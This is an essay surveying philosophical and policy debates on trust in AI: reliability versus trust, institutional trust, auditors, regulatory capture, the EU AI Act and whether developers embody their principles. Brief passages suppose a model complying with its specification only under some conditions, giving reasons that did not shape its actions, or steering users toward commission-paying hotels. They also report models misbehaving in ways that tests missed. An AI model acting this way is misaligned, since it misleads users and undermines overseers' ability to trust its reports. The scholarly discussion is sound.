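Durán and Pozzi survey the debate without joining either side. They call whatever trust adds to reliance the "extra factor" and sort defenders of trust in AI by how they treat this factor. Ferrario and colleagues give an account of trust that does not require it. Starke and colleagues ascribe a minimal kind of agency to AI systems, as the sociologist Bruno Latour did to a Berlin key that residents cannot remove without locking the door behind them. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support responsibility.

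Two other positions place the moral obligations on humans. Nickel holds that a doctor trusts a system when she hands over some of her discretion to it and expects it to work as it should, but that the designers are obliged to make sure it does. Sutrop holds that people who say they trust an AI system are really trusting its makers and users. Durán and Pozzi find it unclear whether Nickel's view leaves any trust in the system itself. They also object to both positions on the grounds that designers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do.

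Durán and Pozzi leave open whether trust requires more than reliability, but insist that researchers should first settle how to establish reliability. One way is to look inside the model, but researchers often do this by using a second, simpler model to explain the first, and then need a reason to believe the second. The alternative, which Durán and Pozzi call computational reliabilism, is to accept that the model is opaque and examine how people built, tested and debated it. For example, when a system from the AI company BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug might raise the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the company's team advised caution for those patients. Such scrutiny is evidence about a system's results even if nobody can trace how it produced them. But when only a few such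 indicators are available, researchers may give each too much weight, a problem Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few".

### AI as part of an institution

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "AI", which can mean a model or the whole arrangement in which people use it. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), use the second meaning and consider systems that help decide whether someone should receive a benefit or a harm, such as a loan or a prison sentence. They argue that such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts and gives the public evidence of both. A lender might meet the second condition by considering that an applicant missed her payments while she was in hospital, even if its scoring model cannot.

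Song and colleagues likewise describe a network of technology, developers, professionals, and legal and social systems. The technology may be only reliable, but the network as a whole is trustworthy because the people and institutions in it behave well. They want each part to meet a minimum standard, so that an accurate model cannot make up for a dishonest developer.

This fits the woman with the cough fairly well, since she depended on a hospital, a radiologist and a company as well as a model. Ryan can accept most of it, because he never denied that people can trust organisations. He discusses an airline passenger who resents the airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee, but he sees no reason to conclude that she trusts every component of the airline, including its software. Trust in the whole arrangement is also hard to act on when something goes wrong. If the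 tumour goes unseen, the woman needs to know whether the hospital bought the wrong product, the radiologist skipped the images or the company hid the error rate.

### Agents that plan and explain themselves

Ryan limited his argument to AI built for specific tasks. In 2024, Manzini and colleagues wrote that assistants able to act capably for their users across many areas did not yet exist, but they do now. A person can ask an agent to move her flight and tell everyone who is meeting her, and it will plan the steps, carry them out and give reasons for its choices, while generally following a model specification written by its developer. It is less clear that such a system has no motives or commitments.

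The claim that AI systems lack motives has become harder to defend. If an agent keeps looking for a seat after three airlines turn it down, its goal explains its behaviour much as a motive would. According to Durán and Pozzi, Chen suggests that AI systems have "derived intentionality", meaning purposes they get from their makers, and that engineers should aim for "a disposition to prove reliable under the trust of others". Researchers could measure whether an agent checks its work more carefully when a user says she will be stranded if it fails. Such a response would at least resemble being moved by the thought that somebody is counting on it.

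An AI system can behave as if it were committed to a value without being committed to it. A sexist employer, for example, may treat women fairly only because of sanctions and would stop if they disappeared. A model may likewise follow its specification only under some conditions, and researchers can test for this. The model's own explanations are weak evidence of commitment, since it may give good reasons that had no effect on what it did.

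A model that followed its specification everywhere, though, would be committed in the game-theoretic sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives, so that others can safely reveal things to it. A shopkeeper's time-locked safe is committed in a similar way, because no robber can get it to open early. This makes the safe extremely useful to the shopkeeper, but this kind of commitment doesn't involve any obligation to him.

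When one person makes a commitment to another, the second person can release the first from it or hold them to account for breaking it. An AI agent that books the wrong flight can apologise and book the right one, but it usually has no money of its own to pay for the traveller's night at the airport. It also can't guarantee that it will keep its word next week, because its developer may have retrained it by then to follow a different specification. A human employee whose company changed its policy could still keep her promise to a customer at her own expense.

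These differences do not depend on whether the agent is conscious, and some of them could change, for instance if a law required agents to carry insurance. But for now, people can rely on an agent's promises only as far as its developer, or the business using it, is willing to honor them. Current agents therefore weaken the premise that AI has no motives much more than the premise that it has no commitments.

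### The assistant and its developer

Manzini and colleagues agree with Ryan that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone, but they still speak of trusting such systems, for two reasons. Many users experience the relationship as trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine, and AI systems are often too unpredictable for people to rely on them as they would on something regular. Neither reason is conclusive. Users' feelings show that they are vulnerable, but not that the feelings are appropriate. Unpredictability doesn't show that trust is the right concept either, since the weather is also unpredictable and people don't trust it.

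What they say about the targets of trust is more useful. They apply their division between competence and alignment to the assistant as well as to its developer, and for a user's trust to be well placed, all four conditions have to hold:

| Target | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It acts in line with the user's values and interests |
| Developer | It can build an assistant with those abilities | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build an assistant aligned with the user |

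Their holiday assistant, which favours companies that pay for access to the user, shows how hard it can be to notice that one of these conditions has failed. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a user asks for a quiet hotel near the station for five nights, at no more than €150 a night. The assistant books one at €140 a night that meets her request, and she gives the assistant five stars. An equally good hotel in the next street cost €115 a night but paid the developer no commission, so she has unknowingly spent an extra €125.

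The assistant understood her request, searched hundreds of hotels and made no mistake with the booking. Its competence helps hide the problem, because she might have started comparing prices herself if it had sent her to a noisy hotel.

An auditor with access to the system could test whether commissions change its recommendations, which an individual user cannot do. The auditor could submit the same 1,000 requests with the commissions switched on and then off. If 300 of the recommendations changed, and those users paid an average of €60 more with the commissions on, the commissions would cost the whole group €18,000, or an average of €18 per request. Few people would notice that amount on a hotel bill.

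Whether the developer has betrayed her depends on the contract. If the developer advertised an assistant that works only for its user, it has betrayed her. If it told her plainly at the start that partner hotels come first, she has made a poor bargain, but it has not betrayed her. A sentence on page 40 of the terms of service would hardly count as telling her. If instead the developer takes no commissions, but the model has learned from old booking data to prefer expensive chains, then the developer means well and the assistant is misaligned by accident. She can fairly expect a correction and perhaps a refund, but the developer has betrayed her only if it knew about the fault and didn't fix it.

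The same concern arises for AI advisers that know a person's goals and history. Queloz has warned that companies or others could use them to "manipulate their users under conditions of unequal power". Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that his design should rule out third-party interference if developers honour it. This is a significant condition, since users usually cannot tell whether developers have met it.

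### What depends on the dispute

Despite this dispute, Ryan, Manzini and colleagues, and Nickel can all agree that the developer with the secret commissions betrayed its user, without having to say that the assistant did. Lewis and Marsh are an exception among the writers Durán and Pozzi discuss. They think that people should judge AI systems by how they function, that refusing to ascribe agency to them is unjustified human exceptionalism, and that a system with a deceptive purpose can betray. They would still have to ask who gave the assistant that purpose.

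Responsibility is more contentious. Matthias argues that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car maker to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the car had made the decision. He seems right, at least where the maker chose to sell the car and profits from it. People often accept responsibility for things they cannot fully control, as dog owners do. A developer who didn't foresee a particular failure may be less blameworthy, but it doesn't follow that the victim should bear the loss.

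Ryan reasonably fears that the word "trustworthy" will let developers escape responsibility, but the word alone cannot have that effect. People have long called cars trustworthy and still expected manufacturers to pay for faulty brakes. Zanotti and colleagues worry instead about engineers treating ethics as one more aspect of reliability. If they did, they might think they could settle every moral question at the design stage, and then nobody would feel responsible for how people later used the system.

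The dispute matters most for deciding whose conduct to examine. Someone who asks only whether "the AI" is trustworthy may test the holiday assistant thoroughly, find that it books excellent hotels, and never ask who pays its developer. Someone who thinks that only people can be trusted might accept a well-meaning developer's word about a model that has learned to prefer expensive hotels. Speaking of trusting a model to keep its contract does no harm, and testing the model can support that trust. But finding out whether anyone has made the user a promise, and means to keep it, requires examining the developer and the business that offers her the model.

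## How a public that cannot inspect AI can have good reason to trust it

Hardly anyone can examine an AI developer. Many people could not name the companies whose models affect them, and some never use these models. If a city uses an AI system to score benefit claims for signs of fraud, a claimant may lose his rent money because of a score he has never seen, from a system he did not choose. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) mentions that Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and stopped after widespread criticism.

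The claimant's interests also differ from those of a taxpayer who wants less fraud and will never be scored. *Humble Machines* (2022) describes public anxiety that AI will treat honest people as untrustworthy, and argues that the resulting distrust is warranted because such mistakes can happen and can have serious consequences. The taxpayer has much less reason to share this anxiety. A single system can therefore give some groups good reason to trust it and others good reason not to, which a national average would hide.

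### AI as an institution

Researchers often model trust in AI on trust between colleagues. One person judges whether another is able, well-meaning and principled, decides whether to accept the risk of depending on him, and then acts. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that the public runs into problems at every stage. People lack the expertise to judge AI systems, and often don't know that they are dealing with one. Deciding whether AI is good for society is also quite unlike deciding whether to leave a task to a colleague. And people can seldom act on their decision, because they are "subject to AI" and not users of it. A benefit claimant who distrusts a welfare office's AI, for example, cannot switch to another office as a customer might switch to another company. Knowles and Richards therefore do not expect market pressure from public distrust to make companies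 improve.

In their view, the public can relate to AI only as an institution. By this they mean neither the models nor the companies, but the wider system that sets rules for the companies and enforces them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Members of the public cannot judge individual AI systems and mostly cannot refuse them.
2. People who cannot judge the parts of a complex system can still trust the whole, if they see that it has working ways of keeping the parts in order.
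3. For AI, this would take agreed rules, experts able to tell whether a system follows them, and authorities with the power to enforce them.
4. Therefore, the public has good reason to trust AI only where such a regulatory system exists and visibly works.

The second premise comes from sociology, mainly from Anthony Giddens. Few patients look up their doctor's qualifications. They see a white coat, know roughly what conduct the profession expects, and may have heard of a bad doctor losing his licence. Knowles and Richards want something similar for AI. Auditors would read documentation that developers had written for audits, and their decisions about particular systems would serve as precedents. The authorities would announce publicly when they withdrew a harmful system. Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how a model works could reduce trust, because it implies that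 individuals are supposed to check it themselves. They would still let people challenge an AI system in court.

This seems right about who should do the checking. Knowles and Richards also believe, though they do not test it, that people distrust AI largely because they sense that these safeguards are missing. Some survey evidence is consistent with this belief. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a cross-national analysis in which confidence in AI's developers and regulation was the strongest driver of trust in AI, although trust in public institutions in general did not automatically carry over to AI.

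A greater difficulty is that people may trust an institution for reasons that don't make it trustworthy. A regulator with an impressive seal and a good press office could announce the withdrawal of a few obscure products every year and leave the large developers alone. People might well mistakenly trust AI more as a result.

### Evidence that people can use

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says she would like more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. She calls simply increasing trust "a stupid aim". If a pollster asks people whether they trust fishmongers, she thinks the sensible reply is "To do what?" To judge whether someone is trustworthy in a particular matter, people need to know whether that person is competent, honest and reliable, and anyone who wants their trust has to give them "usable evidence" of these qualities.

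Publishing more information about AI does not guarantee that the public will have good reason to trust it. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, argues that a flood of unsorted information can leave people more confused and no better able to detect deception. People place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a specific source and run some checks on it. Her example of usable evidence is the returns policy at the shop where she buys socks. She trusts the shop because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking socks back without asking questions. The promise is easy to understand, and a shop whose socks fell apart would lose a lot of money by making it.

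Without such evidence, people tend to go by cues such as polish. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) cites a survey about websites in which the 2,500 respondents mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. The paper recommends "expensive" cues, which a company must spend resources to produce and which therefore offer some protection against deception.

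O'Neill wants people to be able to check what others tell them, while Knowles and Richards don't want people to need technical knowledge of AI. These aims are compatible if people can judge those who inspect the AI. A claimant who cannot evaluate a fraud model can still understand that the city chose and paid its own auditor, or that a tribunal overturned half of last year's decisions. Laux and colleagues call this a second-order assessment, and suggest that laypeople could check whether experts accept outside review.

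O'Neill also warns that badly designed checks can damage the work they are meant to improve. She describes incentives for schools to choose easier exams and for hospitals to favour whichever procedures shorten the waiting list fastest. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. An AI developer that had to report how many safety tests it ran could run many easy ones. O'Neill would prefer "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the work and report on it.

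### The airline passenger

Suppose a woman who knows nothing about aircraft maintenance boards a flight. To apply the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, we can imagine replacing her aircraft with one that looks identical but has a cracked engine part. Her trust would not change, so it appears to be unwarranted, as does that of nearly everyone else on board.

That seems wrong. Under the test, the cracked aircraft is already at the gate, and only the passenger's reaction counts. But if the part had cracked, inspectors would probably have found it and grounded the aircraft, and she would be waiting in the terminal.

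A passenger's safety can depend heavily on aircraft inspectors. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 aircraft due to fly have a dangerous fault, and that inspectors catch 99 of them. A passenger's chance of boarding a faulty aircraft is then about 1 in 100,000. If the inspectors started signing the forms without looking, her chance would rise to 1 in 1,000, but she would notice no difference at the gate.

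An airline passenger's trust therefore has to respond to the state of the inspections, but not to the state of each aircraft. If an accident report or a whistleblower revealed that the inspectors had stopped looking, she should stop trusting the airline. If another passenger would keep trusting it despite such reports, his trust is unwarranted even while the inspections are good and he is as safe as she is.

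It may be better to say that the passenger trusts the aviation system and only relies on the aircraft, but the conclusion is the same. When a whole society does the trusting, the checks can provide the sensitivity that the causal definition requires, and individuals need only respond when they learn that the checks have failed. If hers is the one faulty aircraft in 100,000, her trust in it was reasonable but not well-grounded.

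Researchers can then apply the causal test to the checks as well. They could submit a model with a known fault to its auditors and see whether the auditors reject it. If the auditors approve it, researchers could then find out whether the public would ever hear about the mistake.

AI failures are harder to notice than plane crashes, because a wrongly refused benefit looks just like a correctly refused one. Knowles and Richards note that discrimination by AI is difficult to detect, which makes people less likely to go to court over it. The public could therefore go on trusting checks on AI for years after those checks had failed.

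### What each check needs

Several parties may stand between a developer and the public, including the developer's own testers, outside auditors, a regulator, the courts and journalists. For the public's trust to respond to failures, each party that it depends on needs:

- competence, because an auditor who cannot tell a good fraud model from a bad one will approve both;
- independence from the developer's money and, as far as possible, from its methods;
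- power to act, or access to someone who has it, since finding a crack is little use if nobody can ground the aircraft;
- a route by which failures become public, such as published findings, appeals or legal protection for whistleblowers.

An auditor who uses different tests from the developer's can catch faults the developer missed, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the developer's tests catch 90 of 100 faulty models, and the auditor's tests catch 9 of the remaining 10. One faulty model reaches the public. If the auditor only reran the developer's tests, all 10 would reach the public. The auditor also needs to be independent of the developer's management, because a company can abolish its own checks. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, notes that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft its Ethics & Society division.

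Laux and colleagues warn that telling people a human is involved in a decision made with AI may raise their trust even where the human has little or no effect on the outcome. They report an experiment in Japan in which Aoki asked people about care plans for nursing patients. People who had read that a human was still involved in the decision were more likely to trust a plan prepared with AI over one prepared without it.

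### Who checks the checkers

If the public trusts AI because auditors check it, the public needs a reason to trust the auditors, then a reason to trust whoever oversees them, and so on without end. O'Neill asks whether auditors, examiners and the police are trustworthy, and thinks the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer.

The series need not be endless, because checkers can also watch each other. A regulator can review the auditors, courts can hear complaints against the regulator, journalists can report on all of them, and voters can remove the ministers in charge. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* applies to AI the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies produce trust by building distrust into their institutions. People can then risk trusting because they have some protection if their trust is misplaced.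 Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, similarly write of "watchful trust" where public authorities use AI.

Some evidence about checkers comes from how the systems they certify perform in use, rather than from other checkers. If hospitals keep finding tumours that a certified model missed, they have some reason to doubt whoever certified it. This will not work if every checker depends on the same source, such as the developer's own records of failures. It will also never produce certainty, but O'Neill argues that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete.

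A more practical worry is capture, in which an auditor or regulator serves the industry it is supposed to police. Laux and colleagues examined the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, under which "notified bodies" would assess some high-risk AI systems for a fee. Developers could apparently choose which body to hire, so a lenient body might expect more work, and a few large developers could put considerable pressure on all the bodies. The proposal required the bodies to be independent, but Laux and colleagues doubt that a legal requirement is enough. For many high-risk systems, developers could also do the assessment themselves instead of hiring an outside body.

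A public authority could reduce this danger by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the whole industry, so that no auditor had a particular client to please. Developers would still lobby the authority, and auditors might still hope to work for them one day. When the state itself uses the AI, as with the city's fraud system, it regulates itself, so the courts and the press matter even more. If outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator is captured, its approval gives them little reason to trust a system, even if the regulator is honest.

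### Acceptance without a choice

When people have no choice, O'Neill says, their behaviour is equally poor evidence of trust and of distrust. So if millions of people use an AI service because they have no alternative, a government can't take their use as good evidence that the public trusts it. O'Neill takes behaviour more seriously when people have alternatives. People who really distrust their tap water boil it or buy bottled water, and most people do neither, even if they tell pollsters they distrust it.

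A benefit claimant who distrusts an AI system has no easy alternative to it. Laux and colleagues argue that consent to AI in public services is meaningless in practice unless the government also lets people use those services without AI. Even that option may not help much if it takes nine months longer.

People without a choice can sometimes have good reason to trust a service, although the objection is right about what their use of it can prove. An islander served by a single airline can trust it for the same good reasons as a passenger who can choose among five. But she cannot protect herself by switching, so the checks have to protect her. The same is true of the claimant, which makes the case for a prompt appeal heard by a person particularly strong.

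Individual consent would not make sense for some uses of AI. If claimants could opt out of fraud scoring, those committing fraud would presumably opt out first. A society can consent to such a system only collectively, through legislation and public hearings, and its decision will bind people who opposed it.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The Commission's proposal would have banned AI systems with unacceptable risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". Laux and colleagues object that this treats acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) also describes the proposal as making trustworthiness fundamentally a matter of risk management.

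People may reject a use of AI even if the company behind it keeps every promise, as with the health insurer's risk estimates. A company may also lie to its customers even if its product is as harmless as a music app.

Laux and colleagues also think that trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing checks, so a label that a system earns before it goes on sale implies too much. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, take a more favourable view of the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in 2024. They describe its requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness" for what people cannot assess themselves. They see the Act as dividing the work of assessment among developers, users and public authorities, much like the arrangement that protects airline passengers. But these proxies are useful only if the systems that meet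 them tend to be trustworthy. Ho and Caals observe that someone may find a hospital's procedures complete and up to date and still not trust the hospital, because she doubts that the staff will follow them.

Under the 2021 proposal, developers would mostly have decided for themselves which risks were acceptable. One argument for leaving such decisions to experts is that laypeople and politicians regularly misjudge the costs and benefits of new technology. Experts are better at estimating how often a system will fail, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at deciding how much failure other people should accept.

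Suppose, again with invented figures, that the city's system wrongly flags 190 of 10,000 honest claimants, or 1.9%. It passes because the city's experts accept anything below 2%. In most of the city, it flags 90 of 9,000 honest claimants, or 1%, but in one poor neighbourhood it flags 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Even if the experts measured all this perfectly, they could not determine from their statistics whether catching more fraud elsewhere justifies wrongly flagging 10% of honest claimants in one neighbourhood. A certificate reading "below 2%" would also mislead that neighbourhood's residents. Laux and colleagues note that groups that have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that other people accept, and these residents would be right to distrust the certificate.

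*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that judging whether a risk to human rights is acceptable is not merely a technical matter, and that such judgements will not make AI more trustworthy unless the people who make them have some legitimacy. The paper calls for detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, and for "meaningful input from affected stakeholders".

Following public opinion would not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Kennedy and others that Laux and colleagues describe, people were more troubled when an algorithm failed to predict a crime than when it wrongly predicted one. Many criminal justice systems deliberately treat the second error as worse, to avoid punishing the innocent. Most of the city's voters live elsewhere, so they might also be content with the 10% rate.

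It seems better to divide the decision about how much error to accept between experts and a body that answers to the public. Experts can estimate how many errors a system will make and who will suffer them. The public body can then set the limit after hearing from the people affected, who don't need to understand the model to explain what losing a month's rent does to a family. Basic rights should restrict what even a large majority may accept. The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI likewise hold that some rights, such as human dignity, are not open to trade-offs.

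A claimant who argued for a lower limit on errors and lost may still think the city chose the wrong one. But he can have good reason to trust the city to keep to its limit if the auditors publish the error rate for his neighbourhood and a tribunal can restore his payments before his rent is due.

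## Whether principles must be embodied in development practice

Auditors of the city's fraud system can publish an error rate because the system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and the city keeps the results. A developer decides only once whether to release a particular model, usually in private and with a great deal of money at stake. People who trust a developer are trusting it to decide well on such occasions. The argument that a developer must build its principles into the way it works runs roughly as follows:

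1. Trust in a developer is warranted only if people have good reason to expect it to behave well where outsiders cannot see, and where behaving well is costly.
2. The principles that a developer publishes give little reason to expect this.
3. Tests of the finished model do not give enough reason either, because they cover too few cases.
4. Stable features of how the developer makes decisions do give good reason to expect it.
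5. Therefore, trust in a developer is warranted only if the developer embodies its principles in its practice.

The first premise includes cost because developers who keep their promises only when it costs them nothing will break them just when people need protection. The argument works by elimination, but its premises don't cover every alternative, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. The threat of a lawsuit, for example, might also make a developer behave well.

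### Two developers with the same rule

A developer embodies a principle when the principle changes who makes decisions, what evidence they use and what they decide, even when following it puts the developer at a disadvantage. One way to check is to ask whether any decision would have been different if the developer had never adopted the principle.

Imagine two developers, Brackley and Larkfield. Each has promised never to release a model that scores above 20 on a test of how much it helps untrained people plan a biological attack. Each intends to launch a new model on 1 June, and three weeks before launch, both models score 23.

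Brackley's head of product makes the decision. She asks the safety team to run the test twice more with different graders, who give scores of 20 and 17. The three scores average exactly 20, not above it, so Brackley launches on 1 June.

Larkfield leaves the decision to its head of safety, whose bonus does not depend on launches and whom only the board can overrule. Before anyone ran the test, the staff agreed that an outside laboratory would repeat it and that the higher score would count. The laboratory gets 22, lower than Larkfield's 23, so the 23 counts and the head of safety blocks the launch. Engineers then retrain the model for seven weeks, until it scores 14.

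| | Brackley | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Head of product | Head of safety; only the board can overrule her |
| Evidence | Average of three runs, two of them added after the first result | Higher of two runs, one by an outside laboratory, under a method agreed beforehand |
| Launch date | 1 June, as planned | 20 July, seven weeks late |
| Record | "Passed after further testing" | Both scores, the head of product's objection and an estimated €40 million in lost sales |

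Without the rule, both Brackley and Larkfield would have launched on 1 June. The rule therefore changed Larkfield's decision but not Brackley's. At Brackley, it led the safety team to run two more tests and someone to calculate an average, but the public still got the same model on the same day.

If both models had scored 12 the first time, both developers would have launched on schedule, and outsiders could not have told them apart. Larkfield would still have embodied its rule, because the rule would have stopped it from launching a worse model. The test of whether a developer embodies a principle therefore has to cover what it would do in a range of cases, including some that never arise.

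A single decision can also mislead when a developer has two reasons for it. Suppose Larkfield's largest customer had refused to buy any model that scored above 20. Larkfield would then have delayed the launch even without its rule, so the rule would seem to have made no difference. To find out whether the rule affects Larkfield's decisions, someone would have to check what Larkfield does when no customer cares about the score. A delay alone also proves little, since Brackley could launch seven weeks late because it ran short of chips and claim it was being cautious.

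### Principles without a profession

The second premise was already a common complaint in 2019, when many organisations were publishing ethical principles for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine, which also relies on broad principles but has much more to back them up. He argues that AI development lacks four things:

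- common aims and fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to put someone else's interests first. Doctors have such duties to their patients. AI development has no equivalent of a patient, and companies and their employees owe these duties mainly to shareholders;
- a professional history with settled norms of good conduct;
- proven methods for translating principles into practice;
- robust legal and professional accountability.

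A radiologist who signs reports without looking at the images could lose her licence. Whoever averaged Brackley's scores has no licence to lose.

Part of this list is out of date. Since 2019 the European Union has passed its AI Act, and California has passed a law on frontier models, the most capable ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. Legal accountability is therefore stronger than it was. Developers also have more methods for applying principles, such as tests with thresholds, though these are hardly proven. The first item seems to have changed least. Even supplying everything that is missing would not guarantee ethical AI, since medicine has all four items and still has some bad doctors.

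An experiment suggests that telling people about a principle may not change what they decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, and observed no effect on decisions compared with a control group.

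This is a modest result. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and 168 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Participants may also have agreed with the code before they read it, in which case it had little to change and they might behave well without it. But the experiment does isolate the effect of reading a principle. Much like Brackley's staff, participants didn't need anyone to approve their decisions and faced no consequences for ignoring the code.

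In a later study of companies rather than individuals, Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson examined the firms behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), only Google and OpenAI mentioned "responsible AI" or anything similar on their websites, and none of the four firms explained there how it shaped the design, development and deployment of their chatbots. The researchers also report that responsible AI concepts made up 0.004% of the words in three of the companies' technical documents, and that the chatbots gave vague answers about fairness and democratic values. These last two findings are weaker, because a document can describe a safety test in detail without using the vocabulary of responsible AI, and a chatbot's answers are poor evidence of how its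 developer makes decisions. The lack of an explanation on the websites matters more, because without one readers cannot tell whether a principle has any effect.

The second premise therefore seems right about principles that stand alone, even if a precise one still gives auditors something to check.

### What tests of a finished model leave out

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the model's true rate of dangerous actions were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But if people give the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate just below 3 in 10,000 would mean almost 3,000 dangerous actions every day.

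Even that much confidence depends on the test tasks resembling the ones people will give the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its own staff's use of a model built to work alone for long periods, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Testing before release can also come too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, points out that such tests do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the developer's staff are using it.

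A test of a model also can't show what its developer will do about the result. Brackley's test worked, and its first score was an accurate warning.

The third premise looks too strong for narrow systems, however. Suppose a tumour detector makes no serious errors on 10,000 representative scans, and a hospital uses it on 20,000 scans a year. By the same arithmetic, the hospital can be fairly confident of seeing at most about six serious errors a year. The detector's task stays much the same, and the hospital can keep comparing its answers with biopsy results. A patient could have good reason to trust this detector even if its maker's code of ethics had no effect on how it was developed.

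Someone honest still has to run the tests, and repeat them whenever the maker updates the product. If the maker runs them, it may not disclose that its model does badly on a particular scanner, so its principles matter again. If an independent body runs them, that body's conduct matters much more than the maker's principles. Outcome testing can therefore replace embodying principles in development for a narrow system that outsiders test thoroughly, but not for a general-purpose agent with access to email, code and the internet, because nobody can list the situations it will meet. Developers also try to train good values into such models, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the models follow them.

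### Ethics offices with and without power

According to the fourth premise, stable features of decision-making give people reason to expect good conduct. An ethics office looks like such a feature, and many technology companies have had one. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) ask how anyone can tell whether an ethics office is "merely symbolic", meaning that the company advertises the office as promoting ethical values when it doesn't.

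Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal. Some other writers define it by intentions, but Biddle and colleagues want a definition that outsiders can apply, and outsiders can observe only behaviour. On this definition, a company whose staff sincerely believe in their principles can still be ethics washing if those principles don't sufficiently affect what it does. A company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics isn't ethics washing, though it may be harmful.

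Their main example is a council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to advise on hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their recommendations. After criticism of the membership, Google dissolved the council within nine days of announcing it. Biddle and colleagues think the council would have been symbolic even if it had lasted. Its members might have deliberated carefully and still changed nothing, because they had no authority over the people building the technology.

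What such an office needs, they argue, is power. They borrow a theory from research on organisations, according to which a unit has power if it meets three conditions:

1. It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation, for instance by influencing whether to release a system whose effects are hard to predict.
2. The organisation cannot easily replace it.
3. It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

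In their view, an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power in this sense.

Taken literally, the third condition fits safety work badly. Without a head of safety, Larkfield would do its main work faster, and it would have launched seven weeks sooner. Biddle and colleagues partly answer this by describing circumstances in which losing the office would hurt the company. Customers or the public might demand ethical conduct, a government might require it, or investors and staff whom the company can't easily replace might threaten to leave. This is realistic, but it makes the office's power depend on pressures that can fade, and Biddle and colleagues themselves warn that such pressure is hard to sustain on a private company. The office's influence on decision-making is only as stable as those pressures, which is a real weakness in the fourth premise.

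One question they suggest investigators ask is whether the office can refuse to approve a project and has ever done so, which is closer to the counterfactual test. Larkfield's head of safety can answer yes to both parts.

Biddle and colleagues also consider the objection that a powerless office might still do some good. For example, it might put up flyers about social responsibility, and a researcher who read one might think of a harm she would otherwise have missed. They accept that this is possible, and that a company with a powerless office isn't necessarily ethics washing. In practice, though, it would be hard to tell whether a flyer had helped a researcher in this way or nobody had read it.

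An ethics office with the power to change decisions can still fail to hold a company to its principles. It can be too small for the company it oversees, so that it reviews a few projects properly and never sees the rest. It can enforce the rules on most days and waive them when a deadline is close. It can also be controlled by the people it should restrain and use its power to hide misconduct. In each case, the company could truthfully point to decisions that the office had changed and still be ethics washing. One decision that a principle changed is therefore not enough to show that principles are embodied in the company's practice, especially if the company chose the example.

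A procedure can also continue after it has stopped working. Five years from now, Larkfield's engineers may know the test so well that every model passes, while the laboratory keeps issuing the same report. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, warn that companies may adopt principle-based frameworks only superficially. For example, techniques for explaining a model's decisions may satisfy a regulator but be unintelligible to the people those decisions affect.

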